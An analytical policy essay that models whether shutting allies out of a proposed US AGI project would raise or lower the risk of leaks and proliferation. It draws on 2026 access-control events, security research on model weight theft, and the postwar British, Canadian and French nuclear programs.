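# Whether excluding allies from an AGI project increases total proliferation risk

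## The question and what counts as proliferation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. An AGI project is an effort to build AGI that a government runs or closely oversees. Some American officials and researchers want their government to pursue one. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

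If the United States started such a project, it would have to decide whether to let allied governments join under agreed security rules or to build alone. Allies such as Britain, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have researchers and money, and some have companies that the chip industry depends on.

There are two opposing predictions about what would happen if allies were excluded from an American AGI project. One is that they would start their own frontier programs or spy on the American one to catch up, so the dangerous technology would end up in more places where it could be stolen. The other is that each government that joins adds people, buildings and networks that can leak, so including fewer governments is safer. Both predictions are about where secrets go, and those secrets are of quite different kinds.

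### What there is to protect

Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and the copy works as well as the original. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who gets the file has the whole product of an enormously expensive training run without needing to understand any of it, and can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards. But the file does not contain the methods for building the next model, and its value falls as better models appear.

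Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer train a better model or train it more cheaply. Some may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation, so an employee could pass one on from memory, and network controls wouldn't stop it. The recipient would still need chips, data and engineers to turn the idea into a model. The secret would therefore be much more useful to an allied government with its own data centers and a half-built frontier program than to a criminal gang, which could do little with it.

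Know-how, the practical skill of the staff, can also spread. It includes knowing which of many possible faults is ruining a training run, or which promising idea failed last year and why. Much of it is unwritten. It moves with staff who take new jobs or return home, so it spreads slowly and often legally.

Model weights and knowledge of how to train a model also need different protections. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes encrypting the weights, giving each founding government a part, and allowing decryption only if two thirds of the founders agree. If the engineering works, this would protect the weights well, but it would not stop an engineer from sharing what they remember about how the model was trained.

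An AGI project can use vetting and surveillance to guard against leaks by its own staff. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, changed its practice after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked its files. The agency now requires two authorized people to approve decisions that involve sensitive data or high-risk tasks, and it monitors all staff for unusual activity. The article also notes that, by some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, and that the US government might be unable to complete background checks on a large share of the people it would want to hire. An American project that included no foreign government could still rely heavily on foreign-born staff.

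### What exclusion can mean

Excluding allies means denying their governments and nationals a part in the project, while including them means giving them a part under agreed security rules. Much of the confusion in the debate arises because "a part" is vague.

An ally might get only the use of the models. Its ministries and companies would query a finished system as ordinary customers do, while the weights stayed on American machines. A share in governance would give the ally a vote on what to train, when to pause and who gets the results. Access to weights and methods would mean that allied engineers worked inside the project or that allied data centers held copies of the model.

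A government can have any one of these without the others. For example, under Forethought's proposal, countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models (the most capable models of the day) would still get cheap, restricted use of the project's systems, and companies could buy non-voting shares.

Evidence about one kind of exclusion may not apply to another. When an American directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, allies lost a service for some weeks and could look for another supplier. A government with no say over AGI is in a different position. Forethought argues that states which believed AGI was near would fear "total disempowerment" and might do things that now look far-fetched. How allies reacted in June is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a permanent American monopoly. It could mislead in either direction, since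 a brief interruption might provoke less than a monopoly would, or might prompt allies to start projects they would not have started with uninterrupted access.

The same caution applies to evidence about leaks. A spy inside a shared laboratory shows the risk of giving partners access to methods, but the case has little bearing on allies whose officials only query a finished model, or whose ministers vote on budgets and never see the code. Those allies could still learn something sensitive, since a heavy user can train an imitation on the model's answers and ministers who vote on a training run will want a briefing about it. But the exposure is far smaller than when engineers handle the weights, so an argument against sharing weights does not by itself show that allies should be denied a vote.

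### Whose AGI counts

Proliferation occurs when actors outside the project gain the ability to run or build a model of the project's class. Leakage is proliferation through theft, espionage, disclosure or carelessness. The rest is independent development, in which another actor gains the capability without anyone losing a secret. A parallel program, meaning a frontier AI effort that one or more allies run outside the American project, might involve no leakage.

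By this definition, a friendly democracy's own AGI counts as proliferation. Not everyone would agree that it should, and the choice of definition can determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that Washington excludes France and France responds by building its own AGI. There is then a one in five chance that the model reaches an adversary, either because a foreign intelligence service steals the weights or because the French publish them for anyone to download. Suppose also that letting France into the American project would have created a two in five chance of a leak to the same adversary, and that the project would otherwise have been perfectly secure.

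If every new holder counts as proliferation, exclusion looks three times worse than inclusion, with 1.2 expected new holders (France for certain, plus 0.2 adversaries) compared with 0.4. If only adversaries and criminals count, exclusion looks twice as good on the same facts, with 0.2 expected new holders compared with 0.4. Under this narrower definition, the French program matters only as a place to steal from or as a source of released models.

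Part of the gap comes from the wording. If France is a member of the project, it is not an "actor outside the project", so its share in the model adds nothing to the count. If France had instead built the same model alone, in the same French data center, the count would rise by one, though the data center might be equally attractive to a thief in both cases.

One argument for the broad count is that a carelessly built AGI is dangerous whoever owns it, and a government that is friendly today may not be in ten years. Forethought describes a scenario in which democracies outside the project threaten to cut corners on safety, or even to sell weights to China, to win a place in it. The argument for the narrow count is that most people who worry about proliferation fear that somebody will use the technology for mass harm, and few expect that of an ally like the Netherlands. Some would even welcome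 a second democratic AGI as a check on American power.

Even the narrow count groups together actors who behave differently. Forethought's earlier note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), separates the risk that bad actors in general obtain catastrophic technology from the risk that China steals the weights. Merging Western developers into one project would probably make it harder to steal from, which would stop weaker thieves. But the project would also be a more valuable target, and China has the means and motive to try harder. The note's tentative conclusion is that merging would do more to prevent proliferation to other actors than to prevent Chinese theft. It does not discuss admitting allied governments, but the distinction matters there too, because a security measure that stops a criminal group may barely slow a major intelligence service.

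Total proliferation risk is the risk summed over every program and every channel, including allied programs that exist only because of exclusion. Because the answer depends heavily on what is counted, a comparison has to name the likely new holders as well as give the total.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No multinational AGI project exists, and the American project is still a proposal. The leading models come from private American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026 is a task force rather than a development project. It sits under the director of national intelligence and is meant to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

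Washington has a good deal of informal control over who gets new models and when. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they share it with other "trusted partners". Classified tests of hacking ability determine which models the process covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order stops short of formal licensing. Lawyers writing in Just Security doubted that the president could lawfully have gone further without authority from Congress.

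The arrangement has been less voluntary in practice than the order's text suggests. The June directive against Anthropic came ten days after the order. Two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, then waited until July for clearance to launch broadly. CNBC then reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest systems. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private releases. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". That seems about right for those six weeks, though a company that defied a request might still win in court.

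The administration finished its framework for the process in August but has kept it secret, so allies have no published rule to go by. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework requires high-security storage for the models and detailed logs of who opens them, but that outsiders could not tell whether a foreign government might qualify as a trusted partner. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

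US policy on an ally's access to models can change quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September the White House asked the two companies to withhold new models from the institute until an American review, so that US systems would be secure first. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), relaying a Telegraph story, says the White House had dropped the request by October 11. The stated worry was about which countries could patch their defenses first, and had little to do with British leaks.

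All of this concerns the use of finished or nearly finished models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that limits imposed just before release do not slow development at the frontier. Such limits also do not determine who would govern an AGI project or hold its weights. The events of 2026 are the best recent evidence on how allies respond when they lose access to a product, but they offer only hints about frontier development or control of an AGI project.

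### The two camps

People who favor including allies think that excluding them leads to more AGI programs. Belfield (2025) proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together, alongside a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips. Forethought, which tentatively favors an international project, wants even the countries outside it to benefit, so that they have less reason to steal model weights, spy or race. It also suggests that allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that was developed as a rival to Boeing.

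Those who favor exclusion begin with how poor security already is. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a secure American effort would need, says, "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. That claim alone does not rule out allies, but they argue that if the United States cannot secure a handful of companies under one legal system, it should not add the ministries, contractors and networks of eight other countries.

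Some authors hold parts of both views. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, recommends both programs modeled on the Manhattan Project and international cooperation. Forethought lists more difficult information security among the drawbacks of including more governments. The camps disagree mostly about how many capable programs exclusion would create and how much each admitted government would leak.

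## Adding up the risk: programs, people and attackers

Multiplying probabilities is a rough way to compare the risk from extra programs with the risk from extra members. Nobody has measured most of the probabilities, so any total is a guess, but the arithmetic shows which guesses affect the result most.

### A formula for leaks

Suppose that several programs hold secrets an adversary wants, and that over some fixed period, say five years, program i has a probability pᵢ of leaking. Suppose also that the programs are independent, so that a leak at one makes a leak at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that none of them leaks is then the product of their separate chances of staying sealed, and the chance of at least one leak is

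1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means multiplying the bracketed terms for all the programs. Three programs with a 10% chance each come to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

The American project has some leak probability p whether or not allies join. Each ally that joins brings people, sites and networks, and with them an extra chance d that the secret gets out. Every member therefore multiplies the project's chance of staying sealed by (1 − d). With n members,

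risk with allies included = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)ⁿ

Exclusion removes d but may lead allies to start m parallel programs, each with its own leak probability pₐ. A leak from one of these may do no harm. If the program lags, a thief may already have something as good, from its own laboratories or from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download). Let v be the chance that what leaks gives the thief something new. Then

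risk with allies excluded = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − v·pₐ)ᵐ

Both formulas use the narrow count, so an allied program that never leaks adds nothing to the total. Anyone who counts an ally's AGI as proliferation in itself would need to add the m programs separately.

Both formulas contain (1 − p), so the security of the American project does not affect which policy is safer unless the policy itself changes p.

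### A worked example

Suppose the American project has a 10% chance of leaking, and each of eight allies would add one percentage point by joining. Suppose also that two parallel programs, each with a 30% chance of leaking, will start only if the United States excludes those allies.

| Case | Chance that nothing useful leaks | Chance of a useful leak |
|---|---|---|
| Eight allies included | 0.90 × 0.99⁸ = 0.83 | about 17% |
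| Allies excluded, v = 1 | 0.90 × 0.70² = 0.44 | about 56% |
| Allies excluded, v = 0.2 | 0.90 × 0.94² = 0.80 | about 20% |
| Allies excluded, no parallel programs start | 0.90 | 10% |

If the allied programs are at the frontier, so that any leak would give a thief something new, exclusion is more than three times as risky as inclusion. If only one leak in five would do so, the risks of the two policies are within four percentage points of each other. The risks are equal when (1 − 0.3v)² = 0.99⁸, where v is the share of leaks that would give a thief something new. This gives v ≈ 0.13, below which exclusion is safer.

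At v = 0.2, small changes in the other numbers also reverse the result. Inclusion loses its advantage if each ally adds a little over 1.5% instead of 1%, or if thirteen allies join instead of eight. It also loses its advantage if the allied programs are as secure as the American one, which puts pₐ at 10% and brings the risk under exclusion to about 14%.

Allied programs may be less secure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that the highest level of protection requires powers and facilities that only governments have. Companies also have too little incentive to pay for it, since much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. A subsidized startup in Paris or Tokyo would have both problems. But an allied government that ran its own program could bring in its intelligence services, and then pₐ might not be much higher than p.

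In this example, an ally that would never have built a frontier program still adds its 1% risk when it joins, without reducing the risk of leaks elsewhere. If only two of the eight would have built one, admitting just those two brings the risk down to about 12%. There may be good diplomatic reasons to admit the other six, but doing so would increase the risk.

### Estimating the leak from one member

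d can be estimated from the number of people who know the secret. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models the chance that insiders expose a secret, to test whether large conspiracies could last. If N people know it and each has a chance q per year of giving it away, the yearly rate of exposure is Φ = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, and the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−tΦ). If the staff grows or shrinks, Φ changes and has to be added up over time, as Grimes's *Correction* (2016) explains.

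Grimes estimated q from three scandals that insiders made public. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, came from PRISM, the surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed. The highest, about 245 in a million, came from the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. At the PRISM rate, an American project of 5,000 people would have roughly a 10% chance of a leak over five years, and an ally that brought 500 more people would add about 1 percentage point, the same figures as in the worked example. At the FBI rate, those 500 people would have about a 44% chance of leaking, and a project with eight such allies would almost certainly leak.

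Neither rate applies directly to an AGI project. Grimes's calculation for the PRISM leak counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, though far fewer would have known of the program, so the true rate among those who knew was probably higher. But all three cases are secrets that did come out, and the insiders who exposed them thought their employers were doing wrong. Engineers who believe in their project have less reason to talk. Grimes also modeled public exposure, whereas a paid spy tries to go unnoticed. The figures mainly show how wide the plausible range for d is.

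Headcount is also a crude measure, because access differs widely between jobs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), finds that the risk of theft generally rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with a secret. An allied official who sees only budgets adds little risk. If the project needs 5,000 people anyway, allied engineers who fill some of those posts do not raise the headcount. Their governments' networks and ministries might still raise d, as could differences in loyalty and law between allied and American staff.

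Extra guards also add to the number of people who could pose a risk. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks, argues that more security forces may produce less security. A large multinational inspectorate would reduce some risks and add others.

### One project or several

The closest published analysis is Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought on whether the West should have one AGI project or several. They also consider racing and the concentration of power, and they tentatively argue against merging because of the concentration of power. Their security analysis starts from the attack surface, meaning all the people, sites, machines and suppliers through which someone could steal a secret. This surface grows with the number of projects, because each has its own security systems that can fail, and with the projects'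 combined size, because that means more people and buildings.

Merging projects therefore shrinks the attack surface only if the merged project stays reasonably small. In a reply to a reader, Davidson and Hadshar imagine the government merging three laboratories of 100 employees each, then spending heavily to beat China and expanding the staff to 1,000. The merged project has one set of security systems to defend instead of three, but more than three times as many people who could leak secrets.

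The note leaves out allies because it uses "western" to mean mostly American, and it assumes that AGI will come too soon for any plausible developer to emerge outside the United States and China. Its distinction still applies to allies. Excluding them tends to increase the number of security systems, because each parallel program needs its own, while including them tends to enlarge a single project. The assumption about timing matters more for allies than it did for the note's own question. If no ally could build a serious program in time, excluding allies adds nothing worth stealing, and the risk stays at the 10% in the last row of the table.

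Davidson and Hadshar add that a merged project, besides being a more valuable target, might draw attacks earlier, which would leave less time to build defenses. One reader gave a numerical example in which a thief has a 50% chance of stealing from one central project. If there are three projects, the thief must divide the effort, and the chance against each falls to 33%. The chance of stealing from at least one is still 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. Three projects would be no worse than one only if the chance against each fell to about 21%.

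For allies, the comparable worry is that pooling everyone's talent and money would make the American project a more attractive target, raising p so that it no longer cancels out. In the worked example with v = 0.2, a rise in p from 10% to about 14% would eliminate the advantage of including allies. Prestige alone seems a little unlikely to cause such a rise, since an American AGI project would be near the top of every hostile intelligence service's target list whether or not allies joined. Allied money could cause it by speeding the project to dangerous capabilities before its defenses were ready.

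### Shared suppliers and shared attackers

The formulas treat leaks as independent, but real ones often aren't. A breach at a shared supplier, for example, can expose several competitors' secrets at once. In March 2026 hackers used a compromised security scanner to steal the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. They published two malicious versions of the library, which stayed up for about 40 minutes. The victims included Mercor, a company that has made training data for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that about four terabytes were exposed, possibly including details of how several laboratories select data and train their models.

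The security firm CloudSEK later put the number of affected organizations at about 2,500, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), though it cautioned that this was a reconstruction of who had been exposed. LiteLLM was compromised again in October, when an attacker used a key that its developers had accidentally published in May and never revoked. Users downloaded the new malicious version about 49,000 times, according to Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). Within hours the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through shared software as highly feasible for every class of attacker, and tampering with hardware as much harder for amateurs.

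Allied programs would probably use much of the same software as the American project, which changes the totals. Suppose that any flaw that lets a thief into one of the two allied programs in the worked example also lets the thief into the other, and that both contain much the same things. The two then count as a single program, and with v = 0.2 the total risk is about 15% under exclusion, lower than the 17% under inclusion.

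Shared flaws can also lower the total risk under inclusion. If all eight members run the same systems under the same rules, their separate 1% risks may largely overlap, and the total could fall toward 11%. Correlation therefore favors whichever policy has more overlap among the leaks it adds.

Another of Davidson and Hadshar's readers objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. That is true if their leaks coincide perfectly. With v = 1 and complete overlap, exclusion has a 30% risk, the same as a single allied program. If the leaks are independent, the risk is 56%, because a thief who fails at the weakest program can still succeed at another. However, overlap also makes several simultaneous losses more likely, and a thief who takes methods from four laboratories at once can combine them.

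Programs can share attackers as well as suppliers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, that trained their own models on answers from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. This method, called distillation, requires no break-in, so vetting and locked buildings do little against it. Anyone who can query a model in bulk can use it, and the number of governments in the project hardly affects who can do so.

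The three agencies add that the companies try to take the best capabilities of each model. This is a reason not to set v at zero for a program that trails overall, because a Japanese model that lagged in most subjects but led in controlling robots, for example, would still be worth copying.

### Attackers who could beat any program

A single value of p also hides large differences between thieves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attacks into five classes by the resources behind them. The lowest class is one person with some expertise, a few days and up to $1,000. The second-highest is comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 such operations a year. The highest is comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Even the most capable states can carry out only a handful of these,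 but an AGI project would be an obvious target for one.

No AI developer can yet count on stopping that class of attack. Defenses that plausibly could are called Security Level 5 (SL5). The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) calls for future facilities to have networks with no outside connection and separate enclaves that hold the weights, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The task force behind the draft wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but current AI chips lack some of the necessary features, and hardware takes years to change. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out an SL5 design for future data centers that run finished models.

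If a determined state has a 90% chance of succeeding against the American project and the other numbers in the example stay the same, inclusion gives a risk of 90.8% and exclusion, at v = 0.2, gives 91.2%. The choice hardly matters here, and in practice it would matter even less, because a thief who already has the American weights gains little from an older French model, so v falls as p rises.

Until someone builds much stronger defenses, decisions about allies therefore mostly affect the risk from weaker attackers, such as criminal groups and routine state operations. After that, the argument from d becomes stronger. Once the American site is very hard to break into, a thief will look for another way in, and an allied site may be the easiest. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each weight enclave to one facility. They also leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against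 the most capable states, which is a particular problem for a project with sites in several countries.

### Severity and timing

The formulas also treat every useful leak as equal, though more thieves could use stolen weights than stolen training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who lacks the means to use a method could still sell it to someone who has them.

Comparing expected harm instead of the chance of a leak can change which policy is better. Suppose a leak from the American project, including one through an admitted ally, does 10 units of harm, while a useful leak from an allied program does 4 because the model is weaker. At v = 0.2, exclusion has an expected harm of 0.10 × 10 + 2 × 0.06 × 4, or about 1.5 units, and inclusion has 0.18 × 10, or 1.8. Exclusion is then better, even though it has the higher chance of a leak. Inclusion is better if a leak from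 an allied program does more than about two thirds of the harm of an American one.

That calculation is weighted against including allies, because it assumes that an admitted ally leaks the project's best secrets. An ally could not leak them if it had only a vote, or if each of its engineers saw only one component.

Timing tends to favor exclusion if AGI is near, because an admitted ally can leak from its first day, while an excluded ally's own program may need years before it has anything worth stealing. Secrets also lose value as methods improve. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, according to estimates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Some methods give their owner an advantage for only weeks, others for years. The case for exclusion is weaker if AGI takes a decade, because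 an excluded ally then has time to build a program, catch up and lose its secrets to a thief, and most of what a member leaked in the first year will be obsolete.

### Programs that start anyway, and allied spying

The example has so far assumed that inclusion stops both parallel programs, but it may not. France could join the project and keep funding a national developer, because it wants jobs at home or does not trust Washington to honor the agreement. If both programs go ahead despite inclusion, the example combines the leak risks of both policies, and at v = 0.2 the total risk rises to about 27%. If inclusion stops one of the two, the risk is about 22%, still higher than the 20% under exclusion.

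To break even at v = 0.2, inclusion must prevent about 1.3 of the two programs on average, which means giving each about a 64% chance of being called off. At v = 1, preventing a quarter of a program on average is more than enough. The result depends on how much membership changes whether allies build their own AGI. Admitting an ally does not reduce leaks if it would have built its own AGI under both policies or under neither.

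Exclusion needs one more term, for spying. An ally without a seat might try to steal what it could not share. Under the narrow count, the theft does harm only if the copy then reaches an adversary. Let s be the extra chance that exclusion leads a given ally to steal something important, and r the chance that the stolen copy leaks onward. With n excluded allies,

risk with allies excluded = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − v·pₐ)ᵐ(1 − s·r)ⁿ

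If s is 5% and r is 20%, each excluded ally adds 1%, the same as each admitted ally in the worked example. These effects cancel, so the risk under exclusion, about 27%, is higher than under admission by the full amount that the parallel programs add. The broad count includes any successful theft, so under it each excluded ally adds 5%. Only the spying that exclusion adds counts toward s, since admitted allies might also steal from parts of the project closed to them. A successful theft would also bring the ally's own program closer to the frontier and so raise v.

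### What decides the sign

When the added probabilities are small, the products are close to sums. If the policy does not change p, inclusion lowers the risk of a leak when

n·d < k·v·pₐ + n·s·r

where k is the number of parallel programs that inclusion prevents. In the worked example without spying, the left side is 0.08. The right side is 0.12 if inclusion prevents both programs and 0.06 if it prevents one.

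The argument about parallel programs fails if any of the three factors in k·v·pₐ is close to zero. Allies have to be willing to build programs that they would drop in return for membership, and nuclear and space history helps in judging whether they are. Those programs also have to be close enough to the frontier to hold something new, and fairly easy to steal from. The spying term can favor inclusion even if no ally ever trains its own model. On the other side, n·d depends on how many governments join and what each gets to see, and Washington can negotiate both before it admits anyone.

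## What shut-out allies did in earlier technologies

The United States has shut allies out of strategic technologies before, and only some of them went on to build their own. In 1946 it cut Britain and Canada off from the atomic work they had helped with during the war, and Britain then built a bomb. In the 1970s it limited what France and West Germany could do with satellites launched on American rockets, and Europe then built a rocket. These two cases suggest that exclusion produces parallel programs, but Canada built no bomb, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear weapons programs under American pressure.

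These cases help to estimate k, the number of parallel programs that including allies would prevent, leaving out those that would have started anyway.

### How Britain lost access and regained it

Britain was the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. In July 1941 the Maud Committee, a group of scientists, reported on how to make one from uranium, and by September Winston Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted its advice to go ahead. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project. The British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. A year later the Manhattan Project had overtaken them, Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans were now reluctant to collaborate.

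Roosevelt and Churchill settled the matter in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, sets out its terms. Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same research would share everything. The governments would share information about building and running large plants case by case, and only where it would bring the bomb sooner. After the war, the president would decide what industrial benefits Britain could have. In 1944 the two leaders also agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments chose to end it. Roosevelt told nobody in his government about this second agreement, and when British officials raised it in 1945, the Americans could not find their copy.

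In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Truman later said he had meant basic science, not help with plutonium plants. The bill that became the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, originally offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was debating it and helped those who opposed any sharing. The Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, made it a crime punishable by death to pass restricted atomic data to any foreign country. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

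On January 8, 1947, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and a few other ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, leaving the main economic ministers out of the meeting. Britain first tested one in October 1952, and the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen device a month later. Churchill's government decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb too, and Britain successfully tested one in November 1957.

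By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and President Eisenhower wanted closer cooperation with allies. Congress changed the law, and in July 1958 the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which lets them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. The amended law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own weapons, which in practice meant Britain. An ally that wanted American help therefore had a reason to start its own program first.

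### Whether the cutoff caused the British bomb

Much of the British program predated the Act. In November 1944, while the wartime partnership was still working, senior British scientists met in Washington and drew up plans for an atomic research establishment in Britain. Brown dates contingency plans for plutonium production to September 1945. That December, a committee of ministers approved a reactor and a separation plant that could make enough plutonium for fifteen bombs a year. The chiefs of staff recommended acquiring the weapon in July 1946, a few weeks before Truman signed the Act.

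Britain's plans were also one reason for American reluctance. Arneson lists London's decision to start its own production among the changes that unsettled the wartime arrangements. When Britain announced that it would build large plutonium reactors, American negotiators questioned whether to help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack. Attlee continued with both the program and the talks. According to *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* (1946), published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), he met the Commonwealth prime ministers that May to discuss Britain's atomic research plans and asked them to keep the discussion secret because negotiations with Washington were delicate.

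The effect of including Britain would also have depended on what the United States shared. According to *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper extract from Truman's memoirs, Britain's position in early 1946 was that, until the United Nations could control atomic energy, it should receive either American bombs or the data it needed to start making its own. If Washington had handed over the data, Britain would have built its bomb sooner. A supply of finished bombs might have made a British program unnecessary, though ministers would have had to trust that the supply would continue.

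Ministers' remarks suggest that trust was the difficulty. In October 1946 a cabinet committee was about to reject a uranium enrichment plant as too expensive when the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived late. He said he did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked to as the American secretary of state had just talked to him, and that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack" on top. The quotation comes from an official, Michael Perrin, who recalled it on television in 1982. *The Nuclear Certificate*, the introduction to a collection of British cabinet papers, notes that the minutes contain nothing like it. Brown places the remark in January 1947, when Bevin also argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

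In November 1946 Attlee wrote to Bevin that the Americans should not get the impression that Britain could not manage without them, according to *What's the Context?* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog. In his memoirs he explained that the United States might have gone back to isolationism, and that NATO, which later committed it to defend western Europe, did not yet exist. In a US State Department telegram of June 1947, the American ambassador reported Bevin's complaint that Washington had not kept the wartime agreements. Of these motives, only resentment of the monopoly depended on exclusion from the technology. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the program, concluded that the decision had "emerged" from general assumptions about what a great power needed.

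The closest thing to a test came in 1949, when the United States, Britain and Canada discussed combining their efforts after the first Soviet atomic explosion. Attlee told Parliament in November that they had made good progress (Hansard, 1949). The British suggested that Britain should have nearly all the facilities needed to turn ore into weapons, if only in small numbers. American officials replied on December 2 that leading British and Canadian scientists should instead join the much larger American program, and acknowledged that Britain would have to curtail its own weapons work. Arneson stressed in *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee to the British Secretary* that these were not formal proposals. Two months later, the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy in the British program, ended the small chance of a joint effort.

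Nobody can know whether Attlee would have accepted a firm offer. Britain's opening position suggests that membership would have shrunk its program but not ended it. Exclusion more clearly raised the program's cost, because Britain had to work out for itself much that the Americans already knew.

Exclusion also came too late to keep Britain from learning how to build a bomb. William Penney, who led the British design work, spent the last year of the war at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. *What's the Context?* notes that American officials knew returning scientists made Britain the country most likely to build a bomb next. After three years of partnership and then a cutoff, Britain had both the knowledge and a grievance. The same could happen if allied engineers joined an AGI project and a later president expelled them.

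Even after the cutoff, Britain could bargain with uranium. It received half of the newly available ore and stockpiled more than it needed, while the American program ran short. Under a deal made in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and no longer needed British consent to use the bomb. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine agreed areas, though Arneson concedes that the United States shared less than Britain wanted. An American AGI project that depended on allied suppliers might face similar bargaining.

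### Canada and France

Canada had much of what Britain had. It mined uranium, hosted a large Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal and sat on the committee that oversaw the wartime atomic partnership. In September 1945 it started the first reactor outside the United States. The McMahon Act shut Canada out on the same terms as Britain. But in December 1945, eight months before the Act, the minister in charge, C. D. Howe, told Parliament that Canada had no intention of making atomic bombs, and Canada never made any.

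The two governments wanted different things. Canada had no empire to hold together and no claim to be a great power. It also had little reason to fear that the United States would abandon it, since the Americans could hardly ignore an attack on their own border. Canada is the best evidence that being cut off does not by itself lead a capable ally to build the technology itself.

However, Canada did spread nuclear technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The narrow count of proliferation, which includes only adversaries and criminals, might not count a Canadian or an Indian bomb. But the case shows that an ally with no weapons program can still pass on the means to build a bomb.

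France received far less American help than Britain. A few French scientists had worked at the Montreal laboratory, but France had no part in the Quebec Agreement. *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka's 2018 study of American alliances and nuclear weapons, dates the first official French groups on weapons production to the end of 1954. France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960.

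French leaders mainly wanted to avoid depending on American decisions. American strategy in the 1950s relied heavily on nuclear weapons, and French commanders concluded that a country without its own would have no real say in common defense plans. In 1956 the United States forced France and Britain to abandon their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. In 1959 President de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether his successors would risk American cities to keep Paris free. Sharing bomb designs would not have removed that doubt. Some French officials hoped for American help, but they wanted it for a French program.

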